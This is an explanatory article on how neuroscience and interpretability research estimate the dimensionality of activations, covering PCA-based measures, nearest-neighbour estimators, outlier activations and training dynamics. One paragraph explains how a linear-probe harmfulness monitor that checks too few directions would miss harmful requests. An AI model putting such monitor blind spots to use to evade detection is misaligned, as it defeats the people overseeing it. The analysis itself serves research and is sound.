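# Measuring the Dimensionality of Language Model Activations: What Neuroscience Has Learned

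## What is the dimensionality of a set of activations?

The dimensionality of a set of neural activations is the number of independent quantities needed to describe it. Neuroscientists began to estimate it in the early 2000s, when they could record dozens and then hundreds of brain cells at once, and researchers who study the inner workings of language models have since adopted their measures. The Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question* gives the example of an experimenter who records 100 neurons. If each neuron fires independently, the data have 100 dimensions. But neurons connect to one another, and one variable can describe two cells whose activity always rises and falls together, so 20 dimensions might describe all 100 cells accurately.

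A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. For a group of recorded neurons in a brain, the activation vector lists each neuron's firing rate at one moment. Each vector is a point in a space with one axis per model unit or neuron, and the vectors from many inputs form a cloud of points. Dimensionality is a property of this cloud, not of a single vector, so it can change with the choice of inputs.

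### From a table of activations to a spectrum

In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) start from a sample matrix with P rows, one for each input, and Q columns, one for each neuron. They subtract each column's mean, which centres the data at the origin and leaves only the differences between inputs. Subtracting each row's mean instead gives a different quantity, and the two results generally disagree.

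The covariance matrix, computed from the centred matrix, describes how the cloud spreads by recording how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions of the cloud. The first points along the widest spread, the second along the widest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction's eigenvalue is the variance along it. In decreasing order, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_Q, these variances form the eigenvalue spectrum. This procedure is called principal component analysis (PCA). For two neurons in perfect lockstep, the points fall on a line, so λ₁ is positive and λ₂ is zero.

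Real recordings are less tidy, because noise puts a little variance into almost every direction. Some rule has to settle which directions count. The most common one, according to Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, takes the smallest number K of directions that together reach a chosen share α of the total variance:

(λ₁ + … + λ_K) / (λ₁ + … + λ_Q) ≥ α

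The threshold α, the fraction of variance that the counted dimensions must explain, is typically between 0.8 and 0.99. Suppose the activations of four neurons have covariance eigenvalues of 6, 3, 0.5 and 0.5. The dimensionality is two at α = 0.9 and three at α = 0.95. The participation ratio avoids this threshold by combining all the eigenvalues into one count, which need not be a whole number.

### Ambient, embedding and intrinsic dimension

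The word "dimension" would be ambiguous even with a perfect spectrum. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, separate three meanings. The ambient dimension is the number of recorded neurons, whatever their activity. The embedding dimension is the number of flat directions needed to contain the activity, or in practice a large share of its variance. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on the surface where the activity lies, which neuroscientists call a manifold and which may be curved. Their basic example is a ring, which has an intrinsic dimension of one because a single angle specifies any point on it, whether the ring is flat or warped. A flat ring has an embedding dimension of two, and a warped ring has three or more.

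PCA finds only flat directions. Fadanni and colleagues point out that methods based on the eigenvalue spectrum therefore generally return the embedding dimension, which can be much larger than the intrinsic dimension of a curved surface. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* argues that this gap should be normal, and that activity in many brain regions should appear high-dimensional under linear methods relative to the few variables it encodes.

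One recording of grid cells illustrates all three numbers. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex that each fire at a regular hexagonal pattern of places as an animal moves about. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded them in rats foraging in an open arena. They recorded 149 cells from one module, a group of grid cells whose patterns share a spacing and orientation. The sample matrix had a row for each moment in time and a column for each cell, so the ambient dimension was 149. The first six principal directions held an especially large share of the variance, and directions beyond the sixth were clearly less related to the rat's position, so the embedding dimension was about six.

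To find the shape inside those six dimensions, Gardner and colleagues placed a small ball around every data point, enlarged the balls together, and noted which holes in the merged shape lasted over a wide range of ball sizes. A torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, has one connected piece, two circular holes and one enclosed cavity. All six modules in the study showed these features, which lasted over a wider range than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. Two angles specify a position on a torus, so the intrinsic dimension is two.

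A surface described by two angles can span six flat directions. Gardner and colleagues built an idealised hexagonal torus for comparison, which has three cosine–sine pairs and hence six coordinates, though all three pairs depend on the same two angles. A square torus needs only two pairs, or four coordinates. Both surfaces have an intrinsic dimension of two, but the embedding dimension is six for the hexagonal torus and four for the square one.

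The torus is more than a copy of the arena floor, which is also two-dimensional but has edges. In five of the six modules, position on the torus predicted the cells' activity better than the rat's position in the open arena did. The torus persisted in most modules during sleep, and *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports it in head-fixed mice running on a wheel. But di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology* that neural oscillations play a key role in the torus's appearance, so its shape may depend on the rhythm of firing as well as the code for place.

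Jazayeri and Ostojic distinguish the two because intrinsic dimension reflects what information the neurons carry, while embedding dimension reflects how the brain processes it. As an example of intrinsic dimension, activity in the cells that track which way a mouse is facing lies on a ring, and the angle on the ring is the direction of the head. Embedding dimension matters for processing because a downstream area that takes a weighted sum of many neurons in effect measures activity along a single direction, and a surface that spreads over more flat directions leaves room for several such readouts without interference. In the motor cortex of monkeys, for instance, the signals for preparing a movement and for making it lie in perpendicular subspaces, which could let the animal prepare without moving. However, too many directions can harm generalisation to new situations.

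The part about intrinsic dimension is better supported than the part about embedding. Jazayeri and Ostojic concede that direct evidence for communication through perpendicular linear readouts is lacking, and that an experimenter's success with a linear decoder is no reason to think the brain uses one.

In the essay *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, Perich (2026) accepts the distinction but is more cautious about how useful the numbers are. Early recordings suggested that a handful of components explained most neural activity, while later recordings of many more neurons in mice suggested that nearly all the neurons were needed. Perich sees no conflict, because activity can be high-dimensional in one sense and low-dimensional in another. For example, a printed sheet of paper folded into an origami crane is still a two-dimensional sheet, but it also fills three dimensions. PCA would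 recover the crane's shape but wouldn't help anyone read the text. For the grid cells, Perich counts at least three valid answers (100-plus, about six, and two) and no single best one. Perich worries that arguments over whether activity is high- or low-dimensional will replace work on what the neurons compute.

Perich has contributed to this research. *A neural manifold view of the brain*, which Perich co-wrote with Narain, treats manifolds as descriptions of something biologically real. Grid cells support the warning. Gardner and colleagues found that their activity lies on a torus, which has an intrinsic dimension of two, but so do a flat sheet and a sphere, so the dimension alone could not have identified the shape. Jazayeri and Ostojic take a similar position, writing that measures of dimensionality are very hard to interpret without a concrete hypothesis about the computation.

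### Rows, probes and steering in a language model

Researchers usually study a language model's residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds its output to. The width of this vector is the ambient dimension, which is 4,096 in Qwen3-8B. Estimates of the intrinsic dimension are far lower. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that it peaks at about 19 to 22 in six models whose widths range from 768 to 2,048. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports fewer than 20 effective dimensions on constrained prompts, but this figure describes only the small part of the residual stream through which the model's computation reaches its output.

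Researchers choose what counts as a row. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) uses the last token of each prompt because the answer comes from that position. Using every token gives far more rows, but many of them share the same context, and the cloud mixes word identity, position and topic. Researchers can also average over all the tokens in a prompt, or over all the tokens that share some property. Averaging removes whatever else varies, so the resulting dimension describes that property rather than the full spread of activations.

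Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) took averages of this last kind in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* and found the closest analogue in a language model to the grid-cell torus. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. A correct prediction depends on the number of characters since the last break. For each count from 1 to 150, they averaged the residual stream over all tokens with that count. Six principal directions captured 95% of the variance among these averages, and within those directions the averages formed a twisting curve. The curve's intrinsic dimension is one, because only the count varies along it, and its embedding dimension is about six. They explain the twist as a compromise between giving every count its own perpendicular direction, which would use too many dimensions, and placing the counts on a straight line, which would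 not keep them distinguishable enough.

A standard tool in this work is the linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that reads a property from an activation vector x as a weighted sum, w·x + b, with weights fitted to labelled examples. Gurnee and colleagues' probe recovered the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, even though the model does not store the count along a single straight direction. A probe can read a property accurately from one direction even when the property occupies several.

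Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, subtracted the average vector for that count and added the average for another. Making this change only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter where the model broke the line. In a related test on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that removing the top three principal directions of the character-count averages sharply increased line-breaking errors, while removing three random directions had little or no effect.

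These estimates matter for safety because linear probes can also separate harmful from harmless content, which Chun and colleagues give as a reason to track dimensionality across a model's layers. If a monitor checked only one direction for harmfulness but harmful requests varied along five, it would miss a request that differed from harmless ones only along the other four. An estimate that is too high would add directions that carry topic or phrasing, causing false alarms. A wrong estimate can also mislead researchers about whether a model represents two kinds of input differently. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found a higher intrinsic dimension for nouns than for prepositions at nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. But their sample had more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When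 they used 25 words from each class, with 400 occurrences per word, prepositions had the higher dimension. A comparison of harmful and harmless prompts could go wrong in the same way if one set had a more varied vocabulary.

### How recordings differ from model activations

Neuroscientists developed their measures under constraints that mostly don't apply to language models. The motor cortex alone has tens of millions of neurons, according to *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings*, and an experiment records only a tiny sample of them. In the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a researcher who studies artificial networks lists the advantages of that work over neuroscience, and most of them bear directly on the sample matrix.

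| | Brain recording | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons or units | A small fraction; Gardner and colleagues had 7,671 cells from three rats, and at most 189 grid cells in any module | Every unit in every layer |
| Noise and repeats | Noisy responses and few trials; one experiment with 10,000 mouse neurons showed each image only twice (Simons Foundation) | No recording noise; the same input gives almost exactly the same activations |
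| Inputs | As many as the animal will sit through | As many as the researcher can afford to compute |
| Returning to the same units | Difficult, since probes come out, animals die and neurons change | Always possible while the weights exist |
| Intervention | Possible with specialised methods | Direct editing of any activation |

Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes such access as data "that any neuroscientist would envy", but adds that the numbers still do not amount to an explanation. When estimating dimension, full access solves the problem of missing columns. The rows are still a sample because, as Chun and colleagues note, researchers in both fields can present only a subset of the possible inputs.

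## What does the participation ratio count?

The participation ratio (PR) is a soft count of the directions that carry variance. To derive it, divide each eigenvalue by the total, so that p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of variance along each direction. Then draw two units of variance at random. The chance that both lie along direction i is pᵢ², so the chance that they share a direction, whichever it is, is p₁² + … + p_Q². If D directions have equal shares, this chance is 1/D, and inverting it gives back D. The PR applies the same inversion to any spectrum:

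PR = 1 / (p₁² + … + p_Q²) = (λ₁ + … + λ_Q)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_Q²)

A spectrum of D equal eigenvalues therefore has a PR of exactly D. The earlier example, with eigenvalues of 6, 3, 0.5 and 0.5, has a PR of 10² / 45.5, or about 2.2, compared with the two or three dimensions given by the variance cutoff, depending on the threshold. Chun and colleagues point out that the PR is never larger than the rank, which is the number of eigenvalues above zero. The PR is also much steadier than the rank, since one extra tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by one but barely changes the PR.

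A single large eigenvalue lowers the PR towards 1. If the top direction has a share p₁ of the variance, the sum of squared shares is at least p₁², so the PR cannot exceed 1/p₁². A direction with half the variance limits the PR to 4, and one with 90% limits it to about 1.2, however many other directions there are.

The sum of the squared eigenvalues also equals the sum of the squared entries of the covariance matrix, so researchers can compute the PR without finding any eigenvalues. The PR can be low because the coordinates are correlated, which enlarges the off-diagonal entries, or because a few coordinates have much larger variances than the rest.

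### One spectrum, several answers

A spectrum with one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 eigenvalues of 1 has a total of 199 and a sum of squares of 10,099, so its PR is 199² / 10,099, or about 3.9. It has one wide direction and 99 narrow ones that together hold almost as much variance, so there is no natural group of four. The PR is near 4 because the top direction holds about half the variance. Chun and colleagues cite a finding that the largest eigenvalues, up to the number given by the PR, typically explain 70–80% of the variance, but here the top four explain only 52%.

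A 90% variance cutoff gives 81 directions, the wide one plus 80 narrow ones. This is the right number for someone who wants to compress the data and lose at most 10% of the variance. It depends heavily on the cutoff, with 50% giving one direction and 95% giving 91.

Effective rank uses the entropy of the shares:

effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − … − p_Q ln p_Q)

Like the PR, effective rank equals D when D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, and it is never smaller than the PR. For this spectrum it is about 20, roughly five times the PR, although Fadanni and colleagues write that the two are typically close. Effective rank describes how evenly the variance spreads over all the directions, including those with little variance, while the PR mostly describes how concentrated the variance is in the largest few. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which uses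 both measures to study how varied language models' responses are, attributes such gaps to entropy's greater sensitivity to the tail of the spectrum.

Researchers also use the name "effective rank" for two different formulas. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) computes the shares from the singular values of the activation matrix, which are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues if the data are centred. Taking square roots shrinks the gap between wide and narrow directions, so the effective rank of the same spectrum is about 88 instead of 20.

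Parallel analysis compares the data with a null model, which here is artificial data without correlations between coordinates. As Fadanni and colleagues describe it, the researcher shuffles each column of the sample matrix independently, which preserves each coordinate's variance but breaks the correlations. After many shuffles, the researcher counts the real eigenvalues that exceed a high percentile of the shuffled ones. This count estimates how many directions reflect correlations between coordinates.

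The spectrum alone does not determine this count. Suppose all 100 coordinates have variance 1.99 and each pair has a correlation of about 0.5. With plenty of inputs, the shuffled eigenvalues are all close to 1.99, so only the real eigenvalue of 100 exceeds them and the count is one. If instead the coordinates are uncorrelated, with one having variance 100 and the rest variance 1, the spectrum is the same. But shuffling now leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so the largest real eigenvalue does not exceed the largest shuffled one and the count is zero.

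Different measures give answers just as far apart on real spectra. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) studies a small model that keeps its state in one vector of 2,496 units. The PR of that state is 398, but 90% of the variance spans 1,131 principal directions and 99% spans 2,099. Its stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, is about 40. Depending on the measure, the model can correctly be described as using 2% or 84% of its dimensions.

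### Spectra with no settled dimension

In the second worked example, the eigenvalues fall as 1/n, so the second is half the first and the third is a third of the first. As directions are added, the sum of the eigenvalues keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of the number of directions, while the sum of their squares levels off at about 1.645. The PR therefore rises without limit, from about 48 with 4,096 directions to about 126 with a million.

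| Measure | One eigenvalue of 100 and 99 of 1 | 1/n, 4,096 directions | 1/n, a million directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 2.0 | 8.9 | 14.4 |
| Participation ratio | 3.9 | 48 | 126 |
| Effective rank | 20 | 431 | about 10,900 |
| 90% variance cutoff | 81 | 1,683 | about 237,000 |

Such a spectrum has no fixed dimension, so a better estimator would not find one. This problem is separate from finite-sample bias, the systematic error from having limited inputs or neurons, because the PR would still grow even if we knew every eigenvalue exactly. The PR settles at a finite value when the eigenvalues fall faster than 1/n. For example, it settles at 2.5 if they fall as 1/n². Recordings from mouse visual cortex lie close to the 1/n boundary.

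A difference in PR between language models may therefore reflect only a difference in width. Two models with the same 1/n spectrum would have different PRs if one had 4,096 units and the other 8,192. In that case, the rate of decay is a fairer basis for comparison.

### Centring and rescaling

These figures all assume that the researcher has centred each neuron. Without centring, the average activation vector also contributes to the spectrum. For example, a cloud with variance 1 in each of 100 directions has a centred PR of 100. If its centre lies ten units from the origin and the data are not centred, the direction towards the centre gains 10² = 100, the spectrum becomes one value of 101 and 99 of 1, and the PR falls to 3.9. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* reports the same effect in real embeddings, where the mean direction dominated the uncentred spectrum. The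 gains over a baseline held up without centring, but the absolute values were smaller.

Centring each neuron removes differences in baseline firing rate between neurons, which centring each input preserves. Centring each input instead removes differences in average activity between inputs. If some inputs make every neuron fire more and others make every neuron fire less, centring each neuron preserves this variation as one direction. Chun and colleagues call the dimensionality after centring each neuron "task dimensionality" and recommend it for questions about how a set of stimuli is coded. They call the dimensionality after centring each input "neuron dimensionality" and recommend it for questions about how neurons vary together. Most work on language models is about the first kind of question.

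Researchers can also standardise the data by centring each coordinate and dividing it by its standard deviation, which gives every coordinate a variance of 1. The effect on the PR depends on where the large eigenvalue came from. In the first worked spectrum, standardising raises the PR from 3.9 to 100 if one coordinate has a variance of 100, but leaves it at 3.9 if the coordinates are correlated and have equal variances. Computing the PR with and without standardising is therefore a quick way to test whether a low value comes from a few large coordinates or from a pattern that many coordinates share.

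Standardising does not always help, though. It gives a coordinate that hardly varies the same weight as one that varies a lot, and the size of the variation may matter to the layers that use the coordinate.

### Outlier coordinates in language models

Language models often have a few coordinates with extreme values, which Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) called rogue dimensions in *All Bark and No Bite*. They found that one to five coordinates dominated standard measures of similarity between tokens in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four early models with 768 coordinates each. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. On those figures, that coordinate would account for nearly 99% of the uncentred sum of squares, and the uncentred PR could not exceed about 1.03.

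Centring removes the average of 180 but not the unusually high variance that rogue dimensions also have. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore standardised the coordinates, after which the similarities between words agreed better with human judgements. They also set individual coordinates to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated similarity were not the ones that most affected the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT. A PR near 1 in such a model would therefore be a poor guide to how many dimensions the model uses.

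In newer models, the largest values tend to appear on particular tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found activations up to 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B, they occurred in two fixed coordinates, only on the first token and the first full stop or line break, and their values hardly changed with the input. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) distinguishes these massive activations from outlier dimensions, which take extreme values for most inputs. It finds outlier dimensions in the last layer of many models and traces them to a simple strategy of predicting frequent words.

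Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one sufficiently long vector must dominate the spectrum. Their sample matrix has a row for each token of a single prompt. Let c be the squared length of the first token's vector divided by the sum of the others' squared lengths. The top direction's share is at least c/(c + 1). They use this bound to derive results about entropy, but it also limits the uncentred PR to at most (1 + 1/c)². In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, if the first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, c is about 10 and the PR is at most about 1.2.

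They confirmed the cause in LLaMA3 8B by removing, for the first token only, the contribution of the first layer's feed-forward network, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The first token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, and the entropy of the spectrum stayed near 0.5 in layers where it normally drops to 0.02. Some models needed the same intervention at several layers. Gemma 7B reaches a similar imbalance by shrinking the other tokens' vectors instead of enlarging the first, so a check for large absolute values alone could miss it.

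How much this matters depends on the choice of rows. If the rows are all the tokens in one prompt, centring barely helps, because the first token remains a single extreme point. If the rows are the first tokens of many prompts, their vectors are nearly identical and centring removes most of what they share. If the rows are the last tokens of many prompts, the sample usually contains no extreme vectors, though it still has outlier dimensions.

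A simple remedy for the first case is to drop the affected tokens or rescale every row to the same length. Many models also rescale the rows, in a step called RMSNorm, before each layer reads from the residual stream, so the rescaled rows are closer to what the layers receive. Standardising the coordinates is cruder here, because a coordinate's standard deviation may depend almost entirely on one token, and dividing by it shrinks the coordinate's ordinary variation.

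These changes affect only the researcher's table of activations. Changing the running model is riskier. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which setting massive activations to zero severely degraded a model, while replacing them with their average values did little harm. The model depends on these constant average values, even though they add nothing to centred variance.

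Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, show how outliers can affect a comparison between models. For each layer, they counted the principal directions needed to explain various fractions of the variance. The count collapsed in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, but declined gradually in Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2. The collapse coincided with extreme values in some coordinates. Activations reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

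That low figure for Llama is surprising because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found massive activations in the same model. This may be because Li and Subramani took activations only at the positions of target words. Llama's tokenizer puts a special marker at the start of the text, so no word occupies the first position, whereas GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia normally begin with the text itself. If so, part of the apparent difference in geometry comes from what each model receives as its first token. Dropping the first word of every sentence would test this.

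Recent work suggests that massive activations are a by-product of model design. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early blocks add the extreme values and a few late blocks cancel them. In the seven models they examined, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. They also trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different forms of normalisation. In one variant, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 92, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error, went from 10.1 to 10.0. Two models that predict text equally well could therefore have very different raw PRs. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrow the cause to a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward network. The value of that coordinate controls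 whether massive activations appear.

### Spectra through training and post-training

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked the spectrum during the training of the open models OLMo-2 and Pythia. At many points in training, they recorded the last layer's activation vector for the last token of each of 15,000 web texts. They computed the effective rank and the rate of decay α from the covariance eigenvalues, finding α by fitting the nth largest eigenvalue to n^(−α). A larger α means a steeper spectrum. Unlike effective rank, α does not depend on the model's width.

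Prediction error fell steadily, but effective rank changed direction twice. It first collapsed while the models produced repetitive text. It then grew two- to threefold as their predictions came to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. Finally it shrank again, and most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came in this last phase. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, rose both while effective rank was growing and while it was shrinking again.

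To look for a cause, Li and colleagues analysed a much simpler linear model. It reproduced all three phases only when some outputs were much more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than possible outputs. Language models meet both conditions, so the explanation is plausible, but Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* also found outlier dimensions in the last layer that favour frequent words, so a few coordinates might account for part of the change in effective rank. Repeating the measurement on standardised activations would help to show whether they do.

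They also tested which directions the models needed. When they kept only the top ten principal directions, Pythia-1B's accuracy on SciQ fell from 0.838 to 0.225, about the level of guessing among four options. With only those ten removed, accuracy was 0.849. This supports their choice of effective rank over a count of top directions. It is also a reason for caution about the PR, which depends mostly on the top directions, even though the model did not need them for this test.

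Li and colleagues followed an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, built on Llama 3.1, through three stages of post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, and during direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. It fell during reinforcement learning, in which a program checked the model's answers and rewarded correct ones. After this last stage, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when allowed 16 attempts at each, but fewer when allowed 256, which fits the idea that its answers had become less varied. Because the study followed only one sequence of stages, it cannot separate the effect of each method from the effect of their order.

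*SLPO* (2026) reports a related result for models that reason in a series of activation vectors instead of written words. Reinforcement learning lowered the effective rank of those vectors in every combination of model, dataset and training method tested. The rows here were successive reasoning steps, not separate texts, so the agreement is only in the direction of the change, not its size. The angle between successive steps also grew, even though the steps together spanned fewer effective dimensions.

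A lower effective rank does not by itself indicate a better or worse model. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have generally considered it harmful and have linked it to declining performance in small Pythia models, whereas Li and colleagues saw accuracy improve as it fell. The change may not show up in the weights either. *GRRR* (2026) compared weight matrices across 29 post-training steps and found that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning left their singular values almost unchanged, even when the resulting models behaved differently. The training mainly redistributed the weights' energy among directions, so the effective rank of the weights would have barely changed.

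## Why do estimators give different answers for the same data?

Estimators of dimension disagree for two reasons. They may measure different properties of the same data. For example, one may give the embedding dimension of a curved surface and another its intrinsic dimension. Or they may be meant to measure the same property, but one fails because the points are too few, too noisy or too unevenly spread. Only the second is an error, but a reader can't tell from the estimates alone which has happened.

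The participation ratio, effective rank and parallel analysis all start from the covariance of the whole dataset, while methods for intrinsic dimension usually start from distances between points. A small enough patch of a smooth surface is nearly flat, so the distances from a point to its nearest neighbours depend on the surface's own dimension and very little on how it curves farther away.

### Estimating dimension from close neighbours

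The correlation dimension, which dates from 1983, counts close pairs. Let C(r) be the share of all pairs of points that lie within a distance r of each other. Doubling r doubles this share on a line, quadruples it on a plane and multiplies it by 2^D on a surface of D dimensions. For small r, then,

C(r) ∝ r^D

and D is the slope of ln C(r) plotted against ln r. If 1% of pairs lie within 0.1 of each other and 4% within 0.2, the slope is ln 4 / ln 2 = 2.

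The rule holds only at distances small enough for the surface to look flat and evenly filled, and in high dimensions almost no pairs are that close. In 20 dimensions, halving r divides the number of pairs counted by 2²⁰, or about a million. A sample of 1,400 points has only about a million pairs, so halving r once could leave almost none to count.

Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, work from the K nearest neighbours of each point. They treat these neighbours as scattered at random with constant density (a Poisson process) and find the dimension that makes the observed distances most likely. If r_k is the distance to the kth neighbour, the estimate at that point is

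d = (K − 1) / [ln(r_K/r_1) + ln(r_K/r_2) + … + ln(r_K/r_(K−1))]

Maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) uses the distances from a point to its K nearest neighbours. It divides the Kth neighbour's distance by each nearer neighbour's distance, takes the logarithms of these ratios, and inverts their average to estimate the dimension. In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies just inside its surface, so most neighbours are almost as far away as the Kth. The logarithms are then small and the estimate is large. The method requires the density to be constant out to the Kth neighbour.

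The estimates from all the points can be combined into one in more than one way. Levina and Bickel take a simple average. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) derives a version that averages the inverses of the estimates and then inverts the result, as MacKay and Ghahramani had proposed. For two points with local estimates of 2 and 6, the simple average is 4 and the second method gives 3. Two papers can therefore report different "MLE" values for the same data and the same K.

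TwoNN uses only the two nearest neighbours. Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, compare the volume of the ball that reaches to the first neighbour with the volume of the shell between the first and the second. If the density is constant, both volumes follow the same exponential distribution. The density cancels in their ratio, and the ratio of distances μ = r_2/r_1 follows a simple law:

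P(μ > m) = m^(−d)

On a line, half the points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as the nearest. The fraction falls to a quarter on a plane and one in 1,024 in ten dimensions. To estimate the dimension d, the researcher computes μ, the ratio of the second distance to the first, for every point, sorts the values, and finds the fraction F of points at or below each one. Plotting −ln(1 − F) against ln μ should give a straight line through the origin with slope d.

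Facco and colleagues recommend leaving out the 10% of points with the largest ratios before fitting the line. For 2,500 points in a uniform 14-dimensional cube, this changed the estimate only from 14.09 to 13.91. For 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with extreme outliers, it raised the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16. A TwoNN result is hard to reproduce unless the paper reports how many points were dropped.

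TwoNN needs constant density only as far as each point's second-nearest neighbour, so it copes well with curved surfaces and uneven sampling. But it relies on the shortest distances, where noise matters most. Denti and colleagues placed 5,000 points along a spiral curve in three dimensions and added a little random noise to each coordinate. The curve is one-dimensional, but TwoNN estimated its dimension as 2.99.

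Their remedy, GRIDE, takes the ratio of the distances to two neighbours further out, the n₁th and the n₂th. The density of this ratio is

f(μ) = d (μ^d − 1)^(n₂ − n₁ − 1) / [μ^((n₂ − 1)d + 1) B(n₂ − n₁, n₁)]

where B is the beta function. Researchers usually choose the kth and the 2kth neighbours, which makes the idea easier to follow. The ball that reaches to the 2kth neighbour holds about twice as many points as the ball that reaches to the kth, so it has about twice the volume. The ratio of their radii is therefore about 2^(1/d), or 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten. With k = 1, GRIDE is the same as TwoNN. For larger k the best d has no formula, and a computer has to search for it.

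A larger k reduces the effect of noise, and *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) shows that it also makes different dimensions easier to distinguish. But a larger k also requires the density to be constant over a larger region, as far as the 2kth neighbour. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) proposes choosing the neighbourhood separately for each point to balance these benefits against the density requirement. In work on language models, *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) chooses k from a range of scales over which the estimate is stable.

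### Using distances of every size

The full correlation integral (FCI) avoids the need for close pairs. Erba and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data*, centre the cloud and rescale every point to length 1, which places the points on a sphere. They then measure C(r) at every distance and fit the whole curve, not just its slope near zero. For points spread evenly in all directions of a D-dimensional flat space, the curve is

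C(r) = 1/2 + c ∫ (1 − u²)^((D − 3)/2) du, with u running from 0 to r²/2 − 1

where the constant c makes C(2) equal to 1, since no two points on the sphere can be more than 2 apart. In high dimensions nearly all pairs of points are at right angles as seen from the centre, and hence about 1.41 apart, so the curve rises steeply around that distance. In low dimensions it rises gradually. Even a small sample has plenty of pairs at these distances. According to Fadanni and colleagues, about 20 points can be enough to estimate a dimension of 200 correctly.

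The weakness of FCI is that the formula holds only for flat clouds. On a Swiss roll, a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions, it gives 2.73. Fadanni and colleagues therefore apply it to patches, in a procedure they call local FCI (lFCI):

1. Choose about 100 points at random and take the K nearest neighbours of each as a patch, for many values of K.
2. Estimate the dimension of each patch with FCI.
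3. Discard patches that fit the theoretical curve poorly or that look bent.
4. Collect the remaining estimates in a histogram and report its highest peak, with the 10th and 90th percentiles as a range.

The lFCI method detects bending with a number δ, the distance from a patch's centre of mass to the nearest data point divided by the average distance between nearest neighbours. δ is about 1 for a flat patch, whose centre of mass lies among its points, and larger for a bowl-shaped patch, whose centre of mass lies off the surface. The method discards patches with δ above 2. On the Swiss roll, one patch of 500 points had a δ of 0.9 and an estimate of 2.04, while one of 4,000 points had a δ of about 15 and an estimate of 2.65. The overall lFCI estimate was 2.04.

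### Gaps that more data would not close

Some disagreements between estimators would remain even with unlimited, noiseless data. In *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, De and Chaudhuri (2023) calculated how many linear dimensions the activity of a population of neurons with tuning curves occupies. A neuron with a tuning curve responds most to a preferred value of some variable and less to values further away.

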